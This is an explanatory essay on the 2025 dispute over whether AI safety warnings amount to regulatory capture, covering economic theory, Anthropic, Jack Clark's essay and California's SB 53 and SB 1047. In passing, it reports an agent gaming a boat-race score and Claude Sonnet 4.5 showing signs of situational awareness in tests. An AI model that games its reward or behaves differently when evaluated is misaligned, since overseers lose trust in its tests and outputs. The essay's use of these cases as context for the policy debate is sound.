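# How AI safety researchers and nonprofits answered the regulatory capture accusation in 2025

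## The accusation and what regulatory capture means

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the AI company Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve a regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Applied to AI, the charge is that people who warn of catastrophe, such as AI-aided weapons or loss of human control, are helping large AI companies get rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Officials, investors and some AI researchers made versions of this charge during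 2025 against nonprofits as well as Anthropic.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, saying that they wanted to put safety first. According to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, a co-founder and the company's head of policy, who had just published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. The two sides had already fought over legislation. The Trump administration had proposed federal preemption (overriding or blocking state laws) to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea "too blunt", and Congress passed that summer's budget bill without the measure, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. In September, California enacted SB 53, which requires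 large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back it.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI who co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, extended the accusation from one company to a movement. Sharing one of Sacks's posts, he complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws" for the whole United States. According to Nolan, he also said that the safety lobby and effective altruism had long allied themselves with the left and were angry about losing influence. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and its donors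 fund much of the work on AI risk.

The safety groups he had in mind are mostly small nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode, an advocacy group, co-sponsored SB 53 and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The largest funder of such work is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. These groups sell no AI models, but they have ties to Anthropic, which does. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic took early investment from the safety movement. The accusers could therefore describe the nonprofits and the company as a single interest, and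 much of the later argument is about whether that description is right.

### Stigler and the control of entry

Economists usually trace the idea of capture to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was responding to the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public.

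An industry can ask the state for money, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler thought control of entry was usually worth more than money, and cited the quota on imported oil. The quota cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But every new refiner would have claimed a share of the cash, whereas a rule that keeps newcomers out prevents this. He concluded that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

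In the same paper, Stigler argues that small firms have more influence in politics than in a market, so regulators often treat them generously. Under the oil import quota, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Lenient treatment of small companies is therefore compatible with Stigler's theory, and an exemption for startups does not by itself prove that a rule wasn't captured.

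An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the paper's five core weaknesses and gives that famous sentence as the main example. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, has restated the theory less absolutely, observing that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hurt competition (summarized in Conversable Economist, 2022). Proving that new drugs are safe and effective, as the law requires, is expensive, and large firms can afford it more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 imposed requirements on banks that drove many smaller ones out. Anyone who accepts Peltzman's version has to ask both whether an AI law does any good and who bears its cost, and one answer may favor the law while the other counts against it.

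### Rivals' costs, bootleggers and Baptists

A firm may benefit from a rule that doesn't ban newcomers outright, as long as the rule costs its competitors more than it costs the firm. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Stigler had already described a case from the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks and took part in writing the limits on truck weights. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, and 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

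Suppose a reporting requirement costs every AI developer $2 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion and 20 percent for a startup with $10 million. The large company comes out ahead if the business it keeps from weakened rivals is worth more than its own $2 million. This holds only if the rule applies to those rivals and the cost does not shrink with the size of the firm. If lawmakers exempt the startup, the direct effect disappears, at least until the startup grows large enough for the law to cover it.

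Stigler also tested the truck limits statistically, and his results support a less cynical view than his thesis. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads made longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where states had better roads. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Heavy trucks break up poor road surfaces, so the condition of the roads is at least partly a public concern, and the limits reflected that concern as well as commercial motives.

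Bruce Yandle turned that mixture into a theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He had joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics, and was surprised to find that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors close for the day. The two groups don't need to meet, and the Baptists' objection gives politicians a reason they can state publicly for a law that also profits the bootleggers.

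This theory is more useful in the dispute over AI because it lets the accuser accept that the advocates mean what they say. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere". It casts them as the Baptists and large AI developers as the bootleggers, and argues that the result is the same as if industry had lobbied for the rules directly. R Street has to show that the bootleggers exist, and for this it offers motives. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, five or six companies keep overtaking one another at the technological frontier, and firms under that kind of pressure have often turned to the state. R Street concludes that capture "may be a rational strategy" for incumbents, but it names no AI law that a large developer obtained in this way.

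Sacks later moved towards Yandle's version. On the All-In podcast in March 2026, he allowed that Anthropic might have acted from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors. He still called it regulatory capture because it "plays into the hands of the big companies" (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2026). This accusation claims less about motive than "fear-mongering" did, and it is harder to answer because proof of sincerity does not refute it. He was also objecting to a different kind of rule, a "permissioning regime" under which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips abroad. Such a regime is far closer to the entry licences in Stigler's examples than a duty to publish safety protocols is.

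### What scholars had found about AI

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the most direct study of regulatory capture in AI policy before the 2025 dispute. It defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence produced through an identifiable mechanism. A bad rule that companies did not influence does not count, and neither does a good rule they successfully lobbied for. The definition also covers lobbying to weaken or prevent rules, which most people who discuss capture in AI leave out.

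In January and February 2024 the first author interviewed 17 experts, among them congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and foundations in the United States and Europe. The team approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each expert looked at a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and said which ones mattered. Wei and colleagues reported these counts:

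| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers, who then influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to prominent executives and engineers | 7 |
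| Media capture | Influence over journalists and outlets | 7 |

Most of these experts feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. As an example of agenda-setting, they described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI developers had no reason yet to use regulation to keep competitors out because they had not commercialised their products. The other dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers in an industry of "billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the price of computing already keeps newcomers out.

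That is modest evidence against Sacks's picture. The seventeen interviews record what informed people believed in early 2024, and the point about commercialisation was soon out of date. Some of the remarks also support his view. One former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors had to meet the same standard. Others worried that voluntary schemes, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were setting the agenda for regulation. When a state makes safety policies compulsory, a company that already publishes one spends less on complying than rivals that don't.

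Most experts in the study by Wei and colleagues did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues caution that such accusations can be premature while the rules are still under debate. They also question the sincerity of corporate accusers whose claims of capture seem to serve their own interests, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

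The academic case on the other side appeared in August 2025, two months before Sacks's post. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in the journal *AI & Society*, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf (2025) argued that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, that captured safety rules would cause a variety of harms and injustices, and that too few authors had warned about this. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law article arguing for the courts' general rules over new statutes about technology, gives Metcalf's grounds as rapid innovation, unequal information between companies and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. These are plausible reasons to expect that companies could bend safety rules, whether by making them too strict for newcomers or too soft on everyone, but they don't show whether Anthropic or anyone else had done so in California.

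The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) also leaves the direction of capture open. It lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 cases that fit them in 100 articles, all published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. By then, critics of the industry and critics of the safety movement were using "capture" for nearly opposite complaints.

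### From LeCun's charge to Sacks's

LeCun had made the accusation two years earlier and aimed it more widely. On 29 October 2023, days before the first international AI safety summit, he wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as quoted in Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. He treated the worried scientists separately. In the text DailyAI reproduced, he wrote that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the field like him, were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. These two groups match Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, though LeCun did not use those names. He feared that regulation would end open-source AI and leave a few companies in control of everyone's "digital diet". He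 had a stake in the matter, since his employer, Meta, was releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

Within the week, during the summit, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* replied that not every safety rule amounts to capture, and pointed out that even challengers to the big companies were asking governments to step in.

In 2025 the accusation became the view of the US government. Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris on 11 February (Fortune, 2025) that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Vance, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* paraphrases him as also suggesting that AI companies that ask for regulation might simply be trying to crush future competitors. Vance did not name the companies, but in October Sacks, who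 also wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors and nonprofits, accused Anthropic. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) summarizes the October accusation as the claim that talk of AI safety was a "mere commercial tactic" by one of the four main American companies in the race. In November LeCun repeated his own accusation, this time against Anthropic and again on behalf of open models.

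In 2023 LeCun accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. By the spring of 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by Meta and OpenAI were accusing the "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. The older version of the theory does not easily explain this, because if safety rules protected large AI companies in general, OpenAI and Meta should have welcomed them. An accuser can answer that the rules favour one incumbent over the others, but that narrower claim needs evidence of an advantage that Anthropic has and OpenAI lacks.

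### Five claims in one accusation

By autumn 2025 the accusation had at least five parts, and evidence about one part often has no bearing on another.

The most personal form of the accusation is that the fear is feigned, or at least biased. Feigned fear would leave traces, such as private messages that contradict the public warnings, or warnings that began only once the speaker had a product to protect. The claim is weaker if the same people said the same things before they had money at stake, if they gave something up by saying them, or if experts with nothing to gain agree. Bias is harder to test for, because biased people believe what they say. A test would have to compare people who profit from alarm with equally knowledgeable people who don't, and see whether the first group consistently rates the danger higher, though the danger could be real even if they did.

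The claim that the rules hurt startups is about effects, and it can be true even of well-intentioned laws. The text of a law shows whom it covers, while compliance costs, investors' decisions and companies' moves out of a state would show whether the burden exists in practice. Some laws have a size threshold, which exempts developers below a set revenue, training cost or amount of training compute from some or all duties. A threshold counts against the claim if nearly all startups fall below it and stay there. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives a reason to check again later, because the frontier moves and a threshold fixed today will cover many more models in a few years, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Opposition from the largest companies would be evidence against a general plot by incumbents, but it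 would not prove that small companies can comply cheaply.

In his second sentence, Sacks casts Anthropic as the driving force behind state legislation. He would have support if Anthropic's staff drafted the bills or lobbied legislators before they took an interest themselves, or if sponsors said that the company had persuaded them. Evidence that other people wrote the bills and that Anthropic endorsed them late, or tried to soften them, would count against him. State legislatures saw more than 1,500 AI-related bills in a single year by the R Street Institute's count, so a company's support for a handful of laws on frontier models would need to have had a very large effect to account for a "frenzy".

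The claim about hidden money is that donors with a common outlook pay for much of the movement, conceal that they do, and direct what the groups say. Tax filings and grant databases can settle the first two parts. Direction would show in instructions attached to grants, or in positions that changed after the money came. If a group defies its funder, or attacks a company in which its funder has an interest, that is evidence of independence. One of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues, speaking of industry money in universities, described a case between direction and independence. A funder can pick people who already sincerely agree with it, so it doesn't need to pay anyone to change their mind. The funder then decides whose views are widely heard, even though nobody takes orders or lies.

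The last claim, LeCun's, is that the real target is open models. A ban on releasing model weights would prove this, but a law can have the same effect without mentioning weights. For example, a developer cannot comply with a duty to shut down every copy of a model once strangers have downloaded it. Proposals of that kind would support LeCun's claim, as would private remarks that treat ending open release as the goal. Exemptions for open developers would count against it, and so would safety groups publishing their own models and tools or arguing publicly for open release. Some advocates openly want limits on releasing the most dangerous models, and in their case the question is how many models those limits would cover.

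## The reply that the warnings are sincere

The essay that angered Sacks was originally a talk that Jack Clark gave in early October 2025 to close The Curve, a Berkeley conference that brings together people who want AI to advance faster and people who are afraid of it. Clark published the text in his newsletter on 13 October. Sacks saw it as fear-mongering with a commercial purpose, and Clark's defenders answered that he meant what he wrote.

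### What Clark feared and what he asked for

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade. With AI, he says, people turn on the light and find "true creatures", but many of them would rather keep believing that they see a pile of clothes. He adds that some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to spread that belief, so he too suggests that money is behind the other side's opinions.

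Clark fears that developers are growing systems they don't fully understand, and that these systems acquire complicated goals that don't quite match what people want. His oldest evidence comes from a December 2016 blog post that he and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, wrote about an AI agent learning a boat-racing game by trying to maximise its score. The agent found a high-scoring barrel and kept circling back to hit it, bouncing off walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark thinks a language model is in the same position when its training rewards something that only roughly matches being helpful.

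The newer evidence came from tests of Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September. They showed a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning that the model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI tool. Clark takes no position on whether the model is conscious, but he is frightened that something complicated is happening inside it that its makers can neither fully explain nor predict. He also points out that coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were already writing parts of the software for training later models. He can't rule out that a future system will have its own wishes about how its successor should be designed.

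The boat is a clear example of a machine pursuing its reward instead of its task, but only a score was at risk. The test results for Sonnet 4.5 are better evidence that these systems are hard to predict than that they are dangerous. Clark calls himself an optimist about making AI work for people and says only that success isn't certain. He doesn't claim to have shown that a catastrophe is likely.

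He says he is "deeply afraid", but he asks for little. He wants AI companies to listen more to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders, and he wants the public to demand information from the companies. He says people who worry about jobs should force them to share economic data, and people who worry about misaligned AI (systems with goals their makers didn't intend) should force them to publish details about it. He writes "force us", so Anthropic would have these duties too. The essay doesn't propose licensing developers or limiting who may train a model, which are the first places to look for an incumbent's advantage under Stigler's theory.

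Another passage gives a suspicious reader better grounds for suspicion. Clark is sure that some crisis will come, says that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and wants policy ideas and a disclosure system ready beforehand. He doesn't say what those things might be. Both a patient lobbyist and anyone who sincerely expected a disaster would give this advice.

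Clark's public answer to Sacks was friendly and mostly about regulation. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" because Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. On X he wrote that working with startups had taught Anthropic that simple rules would benefit everyone, especially with a threshold to protect small companies. He compared disclosure by AI developers to the labels on food and medicine. He preferred a federal standard, and said Anthropic had supported SB 53 as a lightweight law that would produce evidence for one. He argued that light rules now make a harsh reaction later less likely, and cited nuclear power as an industry that had suffered such a reaction.

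Clark didn't argue that he was sincere. His point about startups is also weaker than it looks, because the ones he describes are customers that build products on Claude, and Anthropic earns more when they do well. The threshold is the only thing he offered that would help a startup training a competing model.

### Too strange to be a strategy

Others argued on his behalf that the warnings were sincere. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that Anthropic's people were obviously sincere. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, asked Sacks whether he had considered that possibility. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, wrote that nobody would publish something that "sounds as batshit to normies" as this essay unless they believed it. Mowshowitz (2025) collected these replies in *AI #138 Part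 2*, an issue of a widely read newsletter on AI, and added that a company seeking favourable regulation would be unlikely to defy the president's AI adviser.

This is an argument from costly signals. A statement is good evidence of a belief if people who lack the belief would be much less likely to make it. A company that wanted rules for purely commercial reasons could have talked about consumer protection or competition with China. Clark instead compared the company's product to a creature in the dark, which may make him look odd to a senator and gives a cautious customer a reason to hesitate. Roon's testimony has some extra value because he worked for Anthropic's main competitor. Reid Hoffman's statement that Anthropic was "one of the good guys" has less value because, as Nolan noted, his venture capital firm had invested in the company.

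Warnings can also be advertising, however, because a model that frightens its own makers sounds powerful. Clark praises Sonnet 4.5's coding just before he describes its signs of self-awareness. But in a 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, he predicted that AI would bring economic growth of 3 to 5 percent, well below the 20 to 30 percent that some enthusiasts expect. If he had been trying to make the technology sound as powerful as possible, he would have given the higher forecast.

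The point about the White House is harder to assess. If Clark was really perplexed by Sacks's reaction, he hadn't expected it, so the reaction isn't evidence of how strongly he believed what he wrote. But Anthropic had already fought the administration over preemption, and Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", so the company knew that relations were bad. Nolan reported that Sacks said Anthropic had deliberately presented itself as a foe of the administration. Sacks also mentioned that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, which suggests that the feud had hurt Anthropic less than its defenders implied. And since Anthropic hoped to win its rules in California, it could tolerate some hostility from the federal government.

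Sacks had called Anthropic's strategy "sophisticated", but Mowshowitz, who admired Clark's talk, thought the company's political judgement was poor. In *Bending the Curve* (2025), an account of the conference written before Sacks's attack, he complained that Anthropic sometimes provoked the White House and at other times held back, for little gain in either case.

The dates are better evidence of sincerity. The post about the boat appeared more than four years before Anthropic existed. By Clark's account, Amodei said at the time that the boat "explains the safety problem", so both men were worrying about misdirected goals before they had a company that could profit from the worry. Clark had not dropped the subject after the row either. *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (2026) records him in May 2026 talking about AI systems building better AI systems, known as recursive self-improvement,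 by 2028. He may privately believe something else, but Sacks produced no private message or earlier statement that contradicts the essay. Without one, feigned fear is the least likely explanation, as Albergotti also concluded.

### Huang's accusation and the "outrageous lie"

Amodei had faced a similar accusation that summer. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, answered a question in Paris about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, Huang said that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Huang also said Amodei believed that AI was too expensive for anyone else to build, and that only Anthropic should build it because it was powerful enough to take everyone's job. Anthropic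 replied that Amodei had never said that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he had called for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic as well.

On the Big Technology podcast on 30 July, Amodei called the idea that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He was also angry at being called a doomer. His father had died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 percent to about 95 percent within three or four years, and Amodei said this had taught him how urgent it was to solve such problems. Nvidia responded by accusing him of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", more than two months before Sacks used the phrase against Clark.

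Huang quoted nothing that Amodei had said, so Amodei had the stronger case on the public record. But Huang was guessing at a belief, which Amodei could hold without ever stating it. Anthropic would find it hard to deny a weaker version of that belief. Amodei told the podcast that he had left OpenAI because he doubted its leaders' sincerity, and that safety work fails at a company whose leaders are insincere. If he thinks that, he presumably also thinks the world is better off with Anthropic among the leading developers. This is a motive for competing at the frontier, but it falls well short of wanting a monopoly, which a transparency standard would not create anyway.

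The story about his father is moving, but it explains his hopes for AI more than his fears. It counts against the label "doomer" but has little bearing on whether he exaggerates the danger. Both sides also had commercial interests. Anthropic wanted strong controls on chip exports, and Nvidia sells the chips.

### Sincere people who profit

The bootleggers-and-Baptists account of regulation doesn't require anyone to lie, so the evidence above doesn't count against it. Anthropic fits that account awkwardly because it could be both Baptist and bootlegger, with staff who fear AI and a business that gains from rules about it.

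Money can also influence what people sincerely believe. Rob Miles, who makes popular YouTube videos about AI safety, raised this worry about the heads of AI companies in a conversation with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. In Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* (2025), Miles suspected that these leaders gradually come to think in whatever way helps them succeed in their company's internal politics. Someone who had changed in this way would pass every test of sincerity. But Miles expected the opposite bias from the one Sacks alleged. People who run AI companies have strong reasons to conclude that building AI is acceptable, and Miles feared that they had become less worried than they should be.

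Shapira agrees that many people at Anthropic have their hearts in the right place and lose sleep over AI as he does. He objects to what he calls "tractability washing", in which AI companies benefit, on purpose or not, when the public sees safety as a problem that a good team can work on while the rest of the company builds stronger models. That picture assumes the team can finish in time. If it probably can't, Shapira argues, the honest course is to discuss stopping, but the existence of safety teams draws everyone away from that discussion. His example is OpenAI, which set up a team in 2023 to work out how to control superintelligent AI, saw the programme fail and carried on. He thinks Anthropic is arguably the worst offender, because its reputation for caring about safety makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

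Miles disagreed with him about what safety-minded people should do. He said companies would be worse with nobody inside who understands the danger, and that safety-minded employees can refuse to pretend that things are fine. He thought Anthropic could do great good by telling governments plainly that it competes because others do and that it would be better if nobody were building superintelligence. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, is less patient than either of them, and says in Shapira's *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers* that nobody who works at Anthropic can be serious about safety. She also calls Mowshowitz's work "the definition of regulatory capture", which is close to the charge he was defending Anthropic against.

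Shapira's description fits Anthropic's public position. Clark says that alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend, is a hard problem, but he is optimistic about it. Amodei went further on the podcast and called arguments that AI cannot be built safely "nonsense". Whether this position misleads anyone depends on how hard alignment is, and Miles said he found plausible arguments on both sides. If alignment can be achieved in time, Anthropic's description is correct and also happens to benefit the company.

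Sacks and Shapira both think Anthropic's stance on safety is good for its business, but Sacks thinks the company exaggerates the danger to bring about regulation, while Shapira thinks it understates the danger to keep building. A company could in principle do both with different audiences. Still, the critics who share Anthropic's fears do not accuse it of inventing them, and they have nothing to gain by protecting its reputation.

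### Krishnan's questions about uniform beliefs

Sriram Krishnan followed his remark about an "AI safety industrial complex" with a longer statement, which Leicht (2025) calls a "measured articulation of grievances" in *The Devil You Know*, an essay urging the two sides to make a deal. In the text that Mowshowitz reproduces, Krishnan says that AI safety organisations employ smart people, including friends of his, who do good technical work. But he doubts that they are humble enough about their biases, and suspects that they filter evidence because everyone there believes much the same thing. He asks how many of their employees put "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, below 10 percent. He also asks why organisations such as Open Philanthropy fund most of the people who forecast AI timelines (the dates by which AI will reach various levels of ability), and why the forecasters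 don't come from more walks of life. Finally, he asks how often safety groups talk to people who use and sell AI, or to their academic critics.

Krishnan describes a selection effect, in which sincere people who agree with one another hire and fund others who share their views, and so mistake their agreement for evidence. This doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Mowshowitz answered each question and conceded a good deal in some of his answers.

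He thinks a p(doom) of 10 percent is exceptionally low for anyone who has considered what it means to build minds more capable than our own. He would accept the question if the threshold were 50 percent, and says that an organisation where everyone is above 90 percent needs a plan for hearing other views. He also wonders why anyone with a very low estimate would want to work at such a place. This self-selection is probably the main reason staff hold similar views, and it supports Krishnan's point. If only worried people apply, an outsider can learn very little about the danger from the staff's worry.

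The staff are less uniform than Krishnan implies. In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the funder Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had got both the timelines and the chance of disaster wrong (Yudkowsky, 2025). A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the community's most prominent predictions, several of which put human-level AI around 2027, were probably much too early, and that Open Philanthropy's slower forecast deserved some credit. These people disagree about dates and odds, but they all take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky also says that Open Philanthropy's mistaken beliefs determined where the money went, which is close to what Krishnan suspected.

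Mowshowitz answered the question about funding by saying that hardly anyone else will pay for such forecasts. He would like the US government to do it, and regrets that it instead cut the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, the nearest thing it had to a forecasting department. Researchers have also asked outsiders about AI, namely superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. They gave later dates and lower risks than safety researchers do. Mowshowitz considers those answers obvious nonsense, partly because the forecasters had poor incentives. But he concedes that their low estimates have to count against his view, because his side would have been "shouting it from the rooftops" if the superforecasters had put the risk at 50 percent.

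The principle behind this is conservation of expected evidence. If E is a possible result and H a hypothesis, then P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E), so today's confidence must equal the average of what it would become after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, thinks the superforecasters are equally likely to agree or disagree, and would move to 60 percent if they agreed. That person must then drop to 40 percent if they disagree. Poor incentives are a reason to give the forecasters less weight in both cases, not only when their answer is unwelcome.

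Mowshowitz concedes less to the criticism that safety researchers don't talk enough to people who use AI. He says that many of these researchers are software engineers who use AI every day, and that people who use today's models can't tell anyone much about systems that don't exist yet. His argument is reasonable for research on future capabilities but weaker for claims about how quickly businesses will adopt AI or what a law would cost them. He accepts that some researchers should talk to users a lot more than they do.

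Krishnan named three critics he thought safety groups should engage with. Two of them, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, without drastic policy measures or technical breakthroughs. Mowshowitz points out that Open Philanthropy had given Narayanan $863,143 to develop a benchmark for how well AI can do AI research. Kapoor had spoken at The Curve, where he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, debated how far AI can speed up that research. The third, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, criticizes the AI risk movement itself, and Mowshowitz says he ignores her because he thinks she argues in bad faith.

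The grant shows that a researcher could reject the funder's outlook and still get its money. But it is only one grant, and it paid for a measurement that both sides wanted, so we can't infer from it how often sceptics get funding to argue their own case. Who is left out also matters, since it is easier to engage with academics who dispute the forecasts than with a writer who attacks the people making them.

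Krishnan ended by imagining someone in 1997 who studied how much PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, would help terrorists make biological weapons, and who decided that search engines threatened humanity. Krishnan asked how anyone can be sure that AI safety isn't making the same mistake. Mowshowitz answered that almost nobody raised such an alarm about search, whereas many people have raised one about AI, some of them long before the technology worked. This is a real difference, but it doesn't fully answer Krishnan's point, because a large community of people who select one another for their worries could also raise a false alarm.

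Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose first response to Sacks had been scathing, conceded more to Krishnan than Mowshowitz did. He agreed that parts of the AI safety field had relied too much on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, and that forecasting efforts had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise. He said Narayanan and Kapoor's work was worth engaging with and that he had cited them in his last two papers. He was also partly sympathetic on open models. He acknowledged that AI safety groups had lobbied and been influential, particularly with the Biden administration, and that some might say too influential. Leicht likewise writes of "genuine mistakes, overreaches and hasty political alignments" by the safety movement.

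Neither Leicht nor Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted Krishnan's picture of a left-wing lobby that resented its loss of power. Leicht thinks safety advocates are perhaps the least left-aligned and most pro-technology of the opponents that Sacks and his allies face. He suggests that they make a convenient target because they have no senators of their own, whereas attacking people worried about jobs or child safety would start a fight within the Republican Party. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that safety researchers fear a catastrophe, not a loss of influence. He thinks the real disagreement is over whether AI will remain a normal technology or become far more powerful within about ten years. He believes that governments can prepare for the more dangerous possibility without doing much harm if it never arrives. Whether he is right depends on how much the safety laws cost the companies that must follow them, and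 on how many of those companies are small.

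## The reply that size thresholds exempt startups

A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the charge that the company was damaging startups. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), he wrote that SB 53 exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic had supported this exemption and "proposed an early version of it". Like Clark, he added that startups are Anthropic's customers, and he put their number in the tens of thousands. His claim about the exemption is easier to check than anyone's sincerity, since readers can look it up in the law.

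### What the thresholds measure

Thresholds based on compute, training cost and revenue cover increasingly different sets of developers as computing gets cheaper. Each year, more developers can afford to cross a threshold of 10^26 operations. With a threshold of $100 million in training cost, a model of a given size eventually falls below it. A revenue threshold may miss a company that has one of the most capable models in the world but no sales yet.

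SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set thresholds for compute and cost, but not for revenue. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covers models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* said the bill did not affect readers who stayed under both dollar figures and didn't rent out a very large computer cluster.

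A developer above those thresholds had to be able to shut its model down, write and follow a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a developer just over the threshold, the maximum penalty was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

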